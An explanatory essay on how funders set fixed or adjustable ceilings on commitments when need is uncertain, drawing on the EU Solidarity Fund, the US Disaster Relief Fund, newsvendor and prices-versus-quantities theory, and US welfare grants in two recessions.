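# Fixed and adjustable ceilings on commitments when need is uncertain

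## What a ceiling on a commitment is and how it can fail

A ceiling on a commitment is the most that a funder, a government or a company may promise or spend on a purpose in a given period. Finance ministries set ceilings for other ministries, foundations set them for rounds of grants, and companies set them for research departments. They usually have to set the ceiling before anyone knows how much the purpose will need. They can then keep it fixed until the period ends or adjust it as the need becomes clearer, and either choice can go wrong.

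The European Union's Solidarity Fund helps countries pay for emergency work after natural disasters, such as restoring power and water or housing people temporarily. In 2023 its ceiling was €500 million, plus whatever it had left from the year before. Baccini (2023), in *The year that brought EU Solidarity Fund for natural disaster relief*, reports that €400 million went to Turkey after the February earthquakes and about €55 million to Romania and Italy for a drought and a flood in 2022. That left about €45 million, plus the money carried over. Then floods hit Emilia-Romagna in Italy in May, Slovenia in August and the Greek region of Thessaly in September.

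Slovenia's aid alone eventually came to €428 million. Italy and Slovenia got advances, but the full awards had to come out of the following year's allocation, and the countries did not receive the balance until November and December 2024, according to the European Commission's *2024 European Union Solidarity Fund Annual Report* (2026). The fund awarded €1.03 billion for six disasters that occurred in 2023, about twice the old yearly limit. Nobody choosing that limit could have foreseen the earthquake in Turkey or the floods that followed.

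### Ceilings, floors and promises

The European Commission (2019) defines ceilings as limits on spending or revenue fixed by a law or an agreement. A funding target, by contrast, is a sum to aim for, and reaching it would be no reason to stop. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund has a target of $1 billion a year, and donors at its December 2025 pledging event promised just over $300 million for 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Calls for Stepped-Up Commitments to Global Emergency Fund* (2025).

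A commitment is a promise to provide resources, and a disbursement is their actual release. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles the standard aid figures. Its *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* defines a commitment as a firm written obligation backed by the necessary funds. Donors record most commitments at full value, though they may take several years to disburse the money.

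The EU sets one yearly ceiling on commitments and another on payments. For 2026 the European Commission put them at €182.9 billion for commitments and €201.2 billion for payments. The payment ceiling can be higher because many of a year's bills come from commitments made in earlier years, as the Council of the EU's *The multiannual financial framework* explains. A freeze on new commitments therefore saves little cash at first, and a funder can stay within its commitment ceiling every year and still have too many bills fall due in the same year.

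A floor is the least that a funder must commit to a purpose. When the total amount of money is fixed, a floor for one use sets a ceiling on all other uses combined. If a fund holds 100 and must give at least 70 to flood victims, it can give at most 30 to everything else, even if no rule states that limit.

The US Disaster Relief Fund, the main federal account for disaster aid, has worked this way. For the 2019 fiscal year, Congress gave it $12.558 billion and set aside $12 billion of that for major disasters that the president had declared. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026), the law did not list the remaining $558 million separately. That money had to cover firefighting grants, preparations ahead of disasters and most other emergency costs.

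A floor under one use of a fund is equivalent to a ceiling on the other uses only while the size of the fund is fixed. If Congress adds $5 billion in the autumn and leaves the floor alone, the other uses can receive $5 billion more. In the other direction, a cap of 30 on one use of a fund of 100 guarantees 70 to the rest only if the whole fund must be spent. Still, anyone who asks for a guaranteed minimum for one use of a fixed fund is also asking for a limit on every other use, and should be able to say how tight that limit would be.

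### How high, whether it can change, and who decides

Arguments about a ceiling tend to treat three questions as one: how high it is, whether it can change within its period, and who has the authority to change it.

Most of the dispute over the Solidarity Fund was about how high its ceiling should be. Members of the European Parliament wanted to double the yearly amount to €1 billion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed adding €2.5 billion over four years to a reserve that the fund shared with another emergency instrument. In February 2024 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended the budget regulation to give the fund its own limit of €1.144 billion a year in 2024 prices. The new limit is much higher, but raising a ceiling doesn't necessarily make it less rigid. In 2024, the first year the limit applied, Parliament and the Council approved awards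 that added up to about the full amount.

A fixed ceiling stays the same throughout its period regardless of new information, while an adjustable ceiling can change during the period by a procedure the parties set in advance. When the EU amended the law for later years, it replaced one fixed ceiling with another and did not increase the 2023 allocation. Someone who complains that €500 million was too little may want a bigger figure every year or one that rises only in bad years, and the two would have different costs.

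Ceilings also differ in who can change them. The OECD's *Top-down expenditure ceilings* describes two adjustable ceilings. In Sweden, parliament approves a ceiling on central government spending and reopens it only after a change of government or a serious economic shock. In the United Kingdom, the government can change its own limits through a new Spending Review. But a limit that the spender can raise alone is closer to a plan than to a limit. A modest ceiling that an outside body can raise within days may well meet more need than a generous one that nobody can change.

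### Money, real terms and shares

A ceiling also needs a unit. Nearly all OECD countries state theirs in nominal terms, without adjusting for inflation. A nominal ceiling is easy to check against a budget, but the amount it allows buys less as prices rise. Finland sets its overall ceiling in real terms, meaning constant purchasing power, and converts it into current euros for each budget.

The EU does something in between. It states its ceilings in 2018 prices and raises them by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of actual inflation. (The Solidarity Fund's €1.016 billion in 2018 prices becomes €1.144 billion in 2024 prices, or 2% a year.) If prices rise by 5% in a year, a ceiling that goes up by 2% loses nearly 3% of what it could buy, although no one has voted to cut it. Körner (2023), a member of the European Parliament, complained of this loss in a parliamentary question, *The impact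 of inflation on the EU budget*.

The third possibility is a share of some total. The EU's commitment ceiling for 2026 equals 0.95% of the Union's national income, but the EU set it as a sum of money, €182.9 billion. If national income turned out 10% higher than forecast, the ceiling would stay the same and the share would drop to about 0.86%. If the EU had fixed the share instead, the ceiling would have risen by €18 billion. A ceiling fixed as a share rises and falls with the total without any new decision. For a relief fund, the total could easily fall in the year when need is greatest. A share also means little until one knows what it is a share of, as when a company promises a fraction of its computing power to AI safety research.

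### Uncertain need

Whoever sets a limit can still know something about an uncertain need. A probability distribution lists the amounts that might be needed and the chance of each, with the chances adding up to 100%. The managers of an imaginary relief fund might give a 50% chance to a year that needs less than €300 million, 30% to one that needs between €300 million and €600 million, 15% to one that needs between €600 million and €1 billion, and 5% to one that needs more. A ceiling of €600 million would then be enough in four years out of five. Raising it to €1 billion would make it enough in nineteen years out of twenty, but most of the extra €400 million would go unused in most years.

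Disaster costs are moderate in many years and very high in a few. From 2013 to 2025, the US fund's yearly obligations (roughly, commitments) for major disasters other than COVID-19 ranged from $7.8 billion in 2014 to $39.8 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The median was $14.3 billion, but the worst years pulled the average up to $17.9 billion. A $20 billion limit would have covered eight of the thirteen years.

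There are two reasons to distrust that last sentence as a guide to the future. First, spending under a limit is a poor record of need. When the fund ran low in 2017, 2023 and 2024, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which manages it, postponed long-term rebuilding to save cash, including about $8 billion of it in 2023. The postponed need appears in a later year's figures. Second, the distribution itself can shift. FEMA counted three new disasters costing the fund more than $500 million each in fiscal years 2013 to 2016, and twelve in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Disaster Relief Fund* (2025).

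The guess is harder because the administration makes it so early. It usually asks Congress for the fund's money in February, using data from December, about nine months before the fiscal year begins. Most of a hurricane season and a wildfire season falls in between. The request does not forecast new catastrophes. In recent years it has included $2 billion towards their immediate costs, but in 2024 four catastrophes it had left out required more than $4.4 billion.

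### Shortage, waste and exaggerated claims

If need over the year exceeds the ceiling, there is a shortage, and the shortage cost is the harm done by each unit of unmet need. The harm often comes from delay. In April 2026, the US disaster relief fund dropped below $3 billion, and FEMA again limited itself to urgent work, pausing repayments for past disasters. Many of those repayments were owed to rural hospitals, a FEMA official told CBS News (*FEMA's disaster relief fund hits red zone ahead of hurricane season*).

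If need turns out to be below the ceiling, the danger is waste. The loss on each unit provided beyond need is called the surplus cost. A ceiling allows spending but doesn't require it, so a high ceiling wastes nothing by itself. Waste occurs when spenders treat the limit as an entitlement and use it up, or when money stays earmarked for one purpose while another goes short. After floods in the spring of 2014, Romania received €4.2 million from the Solidarity Fund but could show only €1.1 million of eligible spending. The other €3.1 million went back to the EU in March 2022, according to the European Commission's *2025 European Union Solidarity Fund Annual Report* (2026). Anyone who can set only one ceiling has to trade shortage against waste, and there is a standard formula for doing so.

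An adjustable ceiling partly avoids that trade-off, but it can fail in a third way. The party asking for more usually has private information, meaning knowledge of the true need that the limit-setter lacks. If stating a larger need brings a larger sum, that party has an incentive to overstate the need.

The aid that the Solidarity Fund pays for each disaster depends on the damage that a government reports, so a change in the estimate can greatly affect the payment. For a major disaster, the fund pays 2.5% of the damage up to a national threshold and 6% of the damage above it. Spain put the damage from the 2024 Valencia floods at €20.28 billion, and the Commission accepted €18.08 billion. At the 6% rate, the difference was worth about €132 million in aid. For smaller, regional disasters, a region normally gets nothing if the damage is below a threshold. Floods in northern France in 2023 did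 an estimated €1.87 billion of damage against a threshold of €1.84 billion, and France received €46.8 million. An estimate 2% lower would have fallen below the threshold. Damage is hard to measure in the weeks after a flood, and nothing in either case suggests bad faith, but the rules give officials good reason to overstate the damage.

The amount an agency requests can also change for reasons other than need. The UN refugee agency sought $10.6 billion for 2025 and received $3.8 billion. Arab News' *UNHCR gets more than $1.5 bn in pledges for 2027* (2026) reported that the agency is asking for $7.1 billion for 2027, a third less than it sought for 2025. The number of forcibly displaced people fell by only about 4% during 2025. The agency describes the new budget as more tightly prioritised, which probably means that it is now asking for closer to what it can hope to get. A funder that treats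 requests as measurements of need may therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

### Four ways of adjusting

Funders have four main devices for letting a commitment respond to need without giving up the limit altogether.

- A reserve is a sum held back for needs not yet known, like the savings a household keeps in case the boiler breaks.
- An escape clause is a rule that lets the limit be exceeded in stated circumstances, as when a teenager with a weekly allowance may charge a taxi to a parent's card if the last bus has gone.
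- A tranche is one instalment of a commitment, released after a review or when a condition is met, like the third of the price that a homeowner pays the builder once the roof is on.
- A trigger is a measured event that releases money or changes the limit without a fresh decision, as when a travel insurance policy pays a set sum for any flight that lands more than three hours late.

Real arrangements mix them. The Solidarity Fund is itself an escape from a larger ceiling, because it is one of what the European Commission calls special instruments, the only means by which the EU may exceed the limits of its long-term budget. The fund pays in instalments, so Spain received €100 million in April 2025, seven months before Parliament and the Council approved the full €946 million. The fund has also had its own escape clause. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)34* (2020),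 the aid due after earthquakes in Italy came to almost €1.2 billion, more than twice the yearly allocation. The Commission proposed using money carried over from 2016 and part of the 2018 allocation, under a rule for exceptional circumstances that it had never used before.

The damage thresholds determine who qualifies for aid, but meeting them does not automatically trigger payment. The Commission must still assess each application, and Parliament and the Council must approve the aid.

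## How high to set a limit that cannot be changed

A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers in the morning, before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold copies are worthless by evening, and the seller loses a sale whenever a customer finds none left. Economists call this the newsvendor problem. It arises whenever someone has to decide how much of a resource to have available before learning how much people will need, and knows what too much and too little would cost (Porteus, 2008, *The Newsvendor Problem*). A funder setting a fixed ceiling faces roughly the same problem.

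Edgeworth worked out the first version of this problem in *The mathematical theory of banking* (read in 1886, printed in 1888), where he calculated how much cash a bank should keep against withdrawals it cannot predict. The modern treatment comes from *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), which Arrow, Harris and Marschak wrote at a RAND Corporation logistics conference. They meant it for hospitals and government offices as well as businesses, and for reserves of manpower as well as goods. A public body has no sales revenue to count, so it has to put its own value on the work that a shortage would prevent.

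### The rule

Suppose a relief agency will need between €50 million and €150 million next year, with every amount equally likely (a uniform distribution), so average need is €100 million. Each million of unmet need costs €3 million (Cu), after subtracting the million saved by not spending it. Each surplus million costs €1 million (Co), because the money is lost. The funder must choose one limit now and cannot revise it.

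The funder can find the best limit by starting low and checking whether each additional million is worth adding. At a limit of 80, there is a 30% chance that need will turn out lower and the extra million will go to waste, for an expected loss of 0.3. There is a 70% chance that the agency will need the extra million, which would then prevent harm worth 3, for an expected gain of 2.1. So the funder should add it. At 110, the expected loss is 0.6 and the expected gain is 1.2, so the limit should still go up. At 140, the loss is 0.9 and the gain is only 0.3, so the limit is too high. The best limit is 125, where the expected loss and gain are both 0.75.

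In general, let F(Q) be the probability that need is no greater than the limit Q. One more unit costs Co × F(Q) on average and saves Cu × (1 − F(Q)). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the newsvendor rule:

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

The fraction on the right, called the critical fractile, is 3/4 here, so the funder should raise the limit until there is a 75% chance that need will not exceed it. As the limit rises, the expected loss on the next unit grows and the expected gain shrinks, so total cost is lowest where the two are equal. If need comes in lumps, there may be no limit that gives exactly 75%. In that case, *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* prescribes the smallest limit that gives at least 75%.

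With a limit of 125, need is below the limit three times in four, by 37.5 on average, so the average surplus across all cases is 28.1. Need is above the limit one time in four, by 12.5 on average, so the average shortage across all cases is 3.1 and the average harm is 9.4. The surplus and the harm add up to an expected loss of 37.5.

| Limit (€ million) | Chance of a shortage | Average surplus | Average shortage | Expected cost |
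|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75% | 3.1 | 28.1 | 87.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 125 | 25% | 28.1 | 3.1 | 37.5 |
| 150 | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Even the best limit falls short one year in four, so a shortage in any one year is weak evidence that somebody chose the limit badly. A slightly wrong limit, such as 115 or 135, has an expected cost of 39.5, only 2 more than the best limit, so rough estimates can give a funder most of the benefit.

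The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of costs that would justify a given limit under a given probability distribution. The imaginary relief fund in the previous section had an 80% chance of staying within €600 million, so that ceiling is right if a missing euro costs four times as much as a surplus one. The €1 billion ceiling, with its 95% chance, is right only if a missing euro costs nineteen times as much. Arrow and colleagues recommended this kind of check because outside commerce people can estimate the harm of a shortage only roughly. In one of their examples, demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the organisation holds enough stock to meet average demand plus two standard deviations (a measure of spread). It then runs out 2.3% of the time, which is justified if the loss from each missing unit is 44 times the cost of buying and storing one. For three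 standard deviations, the figure is 740. Anyone who promises that a fund will practically never run out is therefore claiming that a missing euro does hundreds of times as much harm as a surplus one.

### Why a budget for average need is usually too small

In an average, a million too much in one year cancels a million too little in another, but their costs may not cancel. With the limit set at the average need of 100, the agency's average surplus and average shortage are both 12.5, but the surplus costs 12.5 and the shortage costs 37.5. If the distribution is symmetric, need exceeds the average half the time. A 50% chance of running out is right only when the unit costs of shortage (Cu) and surplus (Co) are equal, so the average is too low a limit if shortage costs more.

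*The DNA of Supply Chains* describes the same trap at a firm that stocks a perishable antibiotic. Each surplus unit costs the firm $50 in spoilage, and each missing unit costs $150 in air freight. A manager who stocks for average demand and budgets nothing for either cost will go over budget unless demand is exactly average.

When the distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of expensive years, the average lies above the middle of the distribution and already covers more than half the cases. The average can still be too low. The *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* work through an exponential distribution, a common lopsided shape, with average demand of 1 and shortage again three times as costly as surplus. The best quantity is 1.39. (With this shape, shortage has to cost about 1.7 times as much as surplus before the average becomes too low.)

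People tend to stay near the average even when they know the distribution. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) had 34 business students place 30 orders each for an imaginary product. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. When a unit cost 3 francs and sold for 12, which gives the same 3-to-1 ratio as the relief agency's, the best order was 225, and the students ordered too few. When a unit cost 9 francs, the best order was 75, and they ordered too many. Dislike of risk or waste can't explain this pattern, because either would have reduced both orders. The students may have started from the average and adjusted too little, or they may have disliked ordering either more or less than actual demand. Feedback and training did not eliminate the bias.

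*Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from Culverhouse College of Business, describes a later experiment by Cary Deck with more encouraging results. Participants saw hundreds of outcomes, one every few seconds, and moved towards the best quantity. A finance ministry gets one result a year, so it has much less opportunity to learn this way. A budget officer whose superiors judge the forecast by how far it missed also has a reason to aim for the middle of the likely range, whatever a shortage would cost.

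### What a review is worth

Suppose a review could show the funder, before the limit is final, whether need lies in the lower half of the range (50 to 100) or the upper half (100 to 150). The same rule then gives a limit of 87.5 in the first case and 137.5 in the second. Halving the range halves the expected cost, from €37.5 million to €18.75 million. The funder should therefore order the review only if it costs no more than €18.75 million, counting any harm done while the agency waits.

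A second review that halved the range again would be worth half as much, about 9.4. Perfect foresight would remove all surplus and shortage, so it would be worth 37.5, the most any review can be worth.

These values assume that the review is always right. If it identifies the correct half only four times in five, the best limits move towards the middle, to about 97 and 134, and the expected cost falls only to 30.9. The review is then worth about 6.6, roughly a third of the value of one that is always right. Accuracy is therefore likely to matter a great deal when a funder chooses between a quick assessment and a careful one.

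### When unspent money comes back

The newsvendor pays for the papers before the day begins, but a funder's loss from a surplus depends on what happens to the unneeded money. If the agency can return it and the funder can put it to equally good use, the only loss is the delay. If that loss is 0.1 per unit, the critical fractile rises to 3/3.1, or 97%, and the best limit rises to about 147. If a surplus caused no loss, any limit of 150 or more would be best, and uncertainty about need would give no reason for a limit that could ever bind.

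Many budgets lapse at the end of the year instead. An agency may then spend leftover money on things of little value rather than lose it, which brings the surplus cost back towards 1. The surplus cost can also be well above 1. If reserving money for this agency leaves another one short, and each missing million does the same net harm of 3 there, then Co is also 3 and the best limit drops to 100, which is the average need.

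Much of the disagreement about how generous a fixed limit should be may come from different assumptions about this number. Two people can reason correctly from the same forecast of need and arrive at different limits because one assumes that the money will come back and the other assumes that it will not.

### When the harm is out of proportion to the shortage

The basic rule assumes that every missing million does the same harm. But an agency facing a shortage usually gives up its least urgent work first, so the harm per unit rises as the shortage deepens. Suppose the first missing million does harm of 3 and each further million does 0.24 more than the one before, so that after a shortage of 25 million the next million does harm of 9. The best limit then rises from 125 million to about 133 million, and the chance of a shortage falls from one in four to one in six.

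Running out can also do damage that doesn't depend on the size of the shortfall, for example if a government loses its reputation for paying on time. Arrow and colleagues allowed for a lump-sum penalty of this kind. In the relief example, each 4 units of penalty raise the best limit by 1, so a penalty of 20 raises it from 125 to 130, and a penalty of 100 raises it to 150, where a shortage is impossible.

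### When nobody knows the distribution

The rule needs the whole distribution of need, and a new fund may have little more than an average and a rough idea of the spread. Herbert Scarf, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), asked which quantity does best in the worst case, when the planner knows only the mean and the standard deviation. Leaving aside cases where the spread is so wide that it is better to provide nothing, his answer was:

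Q = mean + (standard deviation / 2) × (√(Cu/Co) − √(Co/Cu))

The agency's mean need is 100, with a standard deviation of 28.9. With costs of 3 for shortage and 1 for excess, the limit is 116.7. It is above the mean because shortage costs more, and below 125 because Scarf's planner cannot assume that need is spread evenly.

As Tuan notes in a paper on inventory models, the worst case puts all the probability on two amounts, which here are 83.3, with a chance of 75%, and 150, with a chance of 25%. The limit of 116.7 leaves a surplus of 33.3 in the first case and a shortage of 33.3 in the second, and the expected cost is 50. No other distribution with the same mean and spread gives that limit a higher expected cost. If need turns out to be uniform, the expected cost is 38.9, only 1.4 above the best possible, which seems a small increase in return for the protection. *The distribution free newsboy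 problem* (Gallego and Moon, 1993) gave a much shorter proof of the rule and extended it to buyers who get a second chance to buy.

Scarf's rule doesn't help when even the spread is unknowable. Some distributions are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme amounts are rare but large enough to dominate the average. One example is a Pareto distribution with a mean of 100, a minimum of 33.3 and a tail exponent of 1.5, which makes its standard deviation infinite. Scarf's formula gives no usable answer here, but the newsvendor rule gives a limit of 84. That is below the mean, even though shortage costs three times as much as surplus, because a few enormous years pull the average up so far that 81% of years fall below it. A budget for average need would be too small only if shortage cost more than about 4.2 times as much as surplus.

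At a limit of 84, the expected cost is 152, four times the figure for uniform need, and 126 of it comes from shortages. Raising the limit to 150 increases the expected cost, because the added waste in ordinary years outweighs the harm prevented in extreme ones. No fixed limit deals well with this kind of need. A funder who faces it would probably gain more from a way to pay above the limit in the rare extreme year than from refining the limit.

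The distribution of need is also hard to estimate from a short record. Thirteen years of spending from the US Disaster Relief Fund, for instance, include only three or four years in the top quarter. A planner would have to estimate the 75th percentile from those few years, and one more catastrophe could move the estimate by billions of dollars.

### When a decision is irreversible

Everything so far concerns a single period. If the funder will learn more later, it also matters which of today's choices it can reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a tract of wild land when the future benefits of keeping it wild are uncertain. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but cannot restore it once it is built over. Preservation therefore has an extra value, because it lets the planner act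 on what people learn later. A planner who compares only the expected benefits of the two uses will miss this value and sometimes develop too early. The economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently that year.

Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. A delay that would bring no new information has no quasi-option value.

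In the relief example, if the funder sets the limit at 125 before the review, the value of the review depends on how the limit can change afterwards. The review is worth the full 18.75 if the funder can move the limit either way, 15.6 if the funder can only lower it, and 3.1 if the funder has handed over the money for good and can only add to it. The best fixed limit is already high, so most of what the review can save comes from taking money back when need proves low. A smaller first payment would preserve more of that saving, which is the argument for paying in instalments.

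That argument assumes that the people in need can wait for the review. A larger payment in June comes too late for a family that needed shelter in January. If early shortages do permanent harm and unspent money can be recovered, that is a reason to start high and cut later. Sometimes the harm and the spending are both irreversible. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of irreversible spending, because a boat built for fishing has few other uses if the fishery closes.

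Arrow and Fisher's result is clearest when the choice is all or nothing, but a ceiling can take any value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when there are many possible levels of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. This is often true for a relief agency, since extra food next year does not make up for hunger now. The funder then has to estimate the losses from each starting limit, including the harm done before the review, and cannot assume that the smaller limit is the more cautious one.

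## Capping the amount or charging for each extra unit

A fixed limit reflects only what the funder knew when setting it. The recipient often learns the true need later, and may be the only one who ever does. Asking the recipient how much it needs encourages exaggeration, but the funder can instead charge for each unit and let the recipient decide how many are worth paying for.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out when a charge does better than a fixed amount. He wrote about a planner and a producer, where only the producer knows its costs, and used air pollution as one example. The same algebra applies to a funder and a recipient when only the recipient knows the need.

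### An example with shelter beds

Suppose a city pays for emergency shelter beds and a charity decides who gets them. The charity helps the people in most danger first, so each further night is worth less. Each further night also costs the city more, because the city has to take the money from increasingly valuable services. Before winter starts, the city must either give the charity a fixed number of free nights or set a charge for every night the charity uses.

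Let q be the number of nights, in thousands. In euros:

value of the next night = 20 + u − bq

cost of the next night = 5 + cq

Here b is how fast the value falls, c is how fast the cost rises, and u is a shift in need that only the charity can see. The shift averages zero, and its variance (the average of its square) is s².

Suppose b = 2 and c = 1. In an average winter, u is zero, and value and cost are both €10 at 5,000 nights. The best fixed amount is therefore 5,000 nights, and the best charge is €10 a night.

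Suppose u is equally likely to be +2 (a harsh winter) or −2 (a mild one), so s² = 4. The ideal number of nights is 5,667 in a harsh winter and 4,333 in a mild one. The cap gives 5,000 in both. Under the charge, the charity adds nights until the next one is worth less than €10, so it uses 6,000 in a harsh winter and 4,000 in a mild one. It overreacts because it always pays €10, while the city's own cost rises to €11 in the harsh winter and falls to €9 in the mild one.

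Value and cost are equal at the ideal number of nights. The gap between them widens by b + c for every thousand nights above or below that number. If the number is off by d thousand nights, the total loss is the area of a triangle, (b + c)d²/2.

- Under the cap, d = u/(b + c), so the expected loss is s²/(2(b + c)) = 4/6 = 0.67, or about €667.
- Under the charge, d = u/b − u/(b + c) = cu/(b(b + c)), so the expected loss is c²s²/(2b²(b + c)) = 4/24 = 0.17, or about €167.

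Subtracting the second loss from the first gives Weitzman's result:

gain from charging = s²(b − c)/(2b²)

In this example it is 0.5, or €500. (The money that the charity pays the city is a transfer between them, so it doesn't count as a loss.)

### When each one wins

The charge works better than the cap when b is larger than c, meaning that the value of extra units falls faster than their cost to the funder rises. If the cost didn't rise at all, the charge would be perfect, because the right price would be the same every winter.

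The cap has the smaller expected loss when c is larger than b. This happens when going over the planned amount quickly becomes very expensive, or when the recipient has many uses of nearly equal value, so that a small change in need makes it take far more or far less under a charge. If b were 0.5 in the shelter example, with the same average winter, the charity would respond to the charge by using 9,000 nights in a harsh winter and 1,000 in a mild one. The ideal numbers would be 6,333 and 3,667. The expected loss would be €5,333 under the charge and €1,333 under the cap.

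The variance s² multiplies the whole result but can't change its sign, so greater uncertainty about need makes the choice between a cap and a charge matter more without favouring either one. On Weitzman's analysis, unpredictable need isn't enough to justify a flexible commitment, although people often argue that it is.

Weitzman thought a charge was the riskier choice when planners were unsure of the slopes, because its losses can grow without limit as b approaches zero. He also thought emergencies usually call for fixed quantities. If a rescue needs a certain number of flights, it is better to order that number than to set a price and rely on enough planes being offered.

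### What the result depends on

The formula is exact only if both lines are straight and a change in need shifts the value line up or down without tilting it. It is a reasonable approximation for small changes in need, but a poor one if value or cost jumps at some point, for example if the city has 5,500 beds and would have to open a new building to provide more.

Under a charge, the city must also be able to pay for however many nights the charity takes. That is 6,000 nights in a harsh winter, and it would be more in a worse one. If the city's budget has a hard limit, its cost line in effect turns vertical there, and a cap works best in that case.

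The charity must value beds as the city does. If it had a spending bias, it would take too many beds when the charge equaled the city's true cost. It also needs money of its own. If donations fall in a harsh winter, the charity will book fewer beds even though people need them more, and the city will wrongly conclude that need is low.

Finally, the formula assumes that need is unrelated to the funder's costs. But in a recession, more families need help just as tax revenue falls. Weitzman showed that when need and costs rise together, the fixed amount does better relative to the charge, because under a charge the recipient takes more when each unit costs the funder more. In the shelter example, the charge loses its whole advantage if the cost of a night rises by 50 cents whenever its value rises by €2.

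The choice between a cap and a charge matters only while the city can't adjust the one it has set. If the city could change the cap or the charge every day, and the charity responded at once, either would work.

### A limit that the recipient can pay to exceed

A funder can also combine the two by giving a fixed amount and selling more at a set charge. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed this for pollution. Firms receive a limited number of permits, and if permits become too expensive, they can buy more from the government at a fixed trigger price.

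In the shelter example, the city could give the charity 4,333 nights free and charge €10.67 for each additional night. In a mild winter, the next night is worth only €9.33, so the charity stops at 4,333. In a harsh winter, it buys more nights until it reaches 5,667. Both amounts are ideal, so the expected loss is zero. With more than two kinds of winter, some loss would remain, but a well-chosen mixture of allowance and charge can't do worse than the best cap or the best charge, because both are special cases of the mixture. It becomes a cap if the charge is enormous and a pure charge if the free allowance is zero.

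The mixture also costs the charity much less in a harsh winter, about €14,000 instead of the €60,000 it would pay under the pure charge. The charity still has a reason not to book a bed that would do little good.

Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, compared a carbon tax, a permit system and a mixture of the two in a model of the world economy and climate. The best tax produced an expected gain of $337 billion, the best permit system produced only $69 billion, and the best mixture did slightly better than the tax. The mixture was especially useful when the limit was badly set. Holding emissions to their 1990 level was far too strict in the model, but the outcome was much better if firms could buy extra permits at $100 per ton of carbon. These figures depend on a 1990s model in which the damage from each further ton hardly changes with the amount emitted, which strongly favours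 a price. Still, a charge for exceeding the limit may be most valuable to a funder who suspects that its limit is wrong.

A funder with a hard budget can't sell unlimited extras. Murray, Newell and Pizer suggested capping the number of extra permits as well as charging for them, and called this an allowance reserve. The recipient gets a set amount free and can buy more up to a final limit.

### Block grants and matching grants in US welfare

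The United States has tried several of these arrangements in programmes for the poor. Until 1996, the main source of cash for poor families with children was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). States ran it, and the federal government repaid a percentage of whatever they spent, without limit. This arrangement, called a matching grant, works like a charge on each extra dollar of aid. If the federal government pays 60 cents of each dollar, the state pays the other 40 and can provide as much aid as it wants at that price.

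In 1996, Congress replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a block grant, or fixed sum, that states can spend on a broad range of purposes. The grant is $16.4 billion a year, and Congress based each state's share on what the state had received in the early to mid-1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026). Once a state has used up its grant, it pays the full cost of any further aid. Each state must also spend at least 75% or 80% of what it spent from its own funds in 1994.

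Two larger programmes stayed open-ended. Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, is a matching grant. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, had no fixed total in the two recessions described below, and states paid nothing towards its benefits. The federal government paid for everyone who qualified and enrolled, so only the eligibility rules and the size of the benefits limited spending.

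### How the programmes responded to two recessions

Hembre, Moffitt and Ziliak (2024), in *Is This Time Different?*, used monthly records from every state to compare the recession that began in December 2007 with the one in 2020. The number of people on SNAP rose by about 60% in the first and 20% in the second, but the first downturn lasted much longer. For a given percentage fall in employment, SNAP enrollment responded almost twice as strongly in 2020.

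TANF's basic grant didn't change in either recession. In 1996, Congress set up a $2 billion contingency fund to help states in a downturn. The fund paid out $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2009 but only $212 million in 2010, according to *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Contingency Fund* (Swegle and Adams, 2026). The original money ran out early in fiscal year 2010, while unemployment was still high.

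Congress had to create a temporary $5 billion emergency fund for 2009 and 2010. It repaid states for 80% of any increase in their spending on cash aid, short-term help and subsidised jobs, so an extra dollar of aid cost a state 20 cents until the fund ran out. Together, the basic grant and the fund resembled an allowance reserve. States used all of the fund by the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TANF Emergency Contingency Fund*.

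States got no such offer in 2020. The number of families on TANF rose by 9% between February and June, then fell, and by September 2021 it was 15% below its pre-pandemic level. Congress added $1 billion in March 2021, but divided the money by formula and restricted its use. Hembre and colleagues found that TANF responded more strongly in the earlier recession, and think the emergency fund is the likely reason.

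Comparing TANF with and without matched money probably gives better evidence about caps than comparing TANF with SNAP. SNAP is open to almost anyone poor enough, while TANF serves only families with children and has work requirements and time limits, so TANF would probably respond less than SNAP even with unlimited money. The comparison within TANF is imperfect too, because in 2020 Congress also sent households cheques and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which left fewer families in need of TANF. Earlier studies reviewed by Hembre and colleagues found that TANF's response in the first recession was no stronger than in other years, or was weaker than in earlier downturns.

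Medicaid shows that matched money does not always follow need. Enrolment grew by 19% during the pandemic, but a law of March 2020 had barred states from removing anyone from the programme. Hembre and colleagues separated the effect of employment from long-term growth and found essentially no response to the business cycle. Congress also raised the federal share of Medicaid's costs in both recessions, which lowered the charge to states when their revenue was weak. Under a fixed matching rate, states would have had to find more money during those periods.

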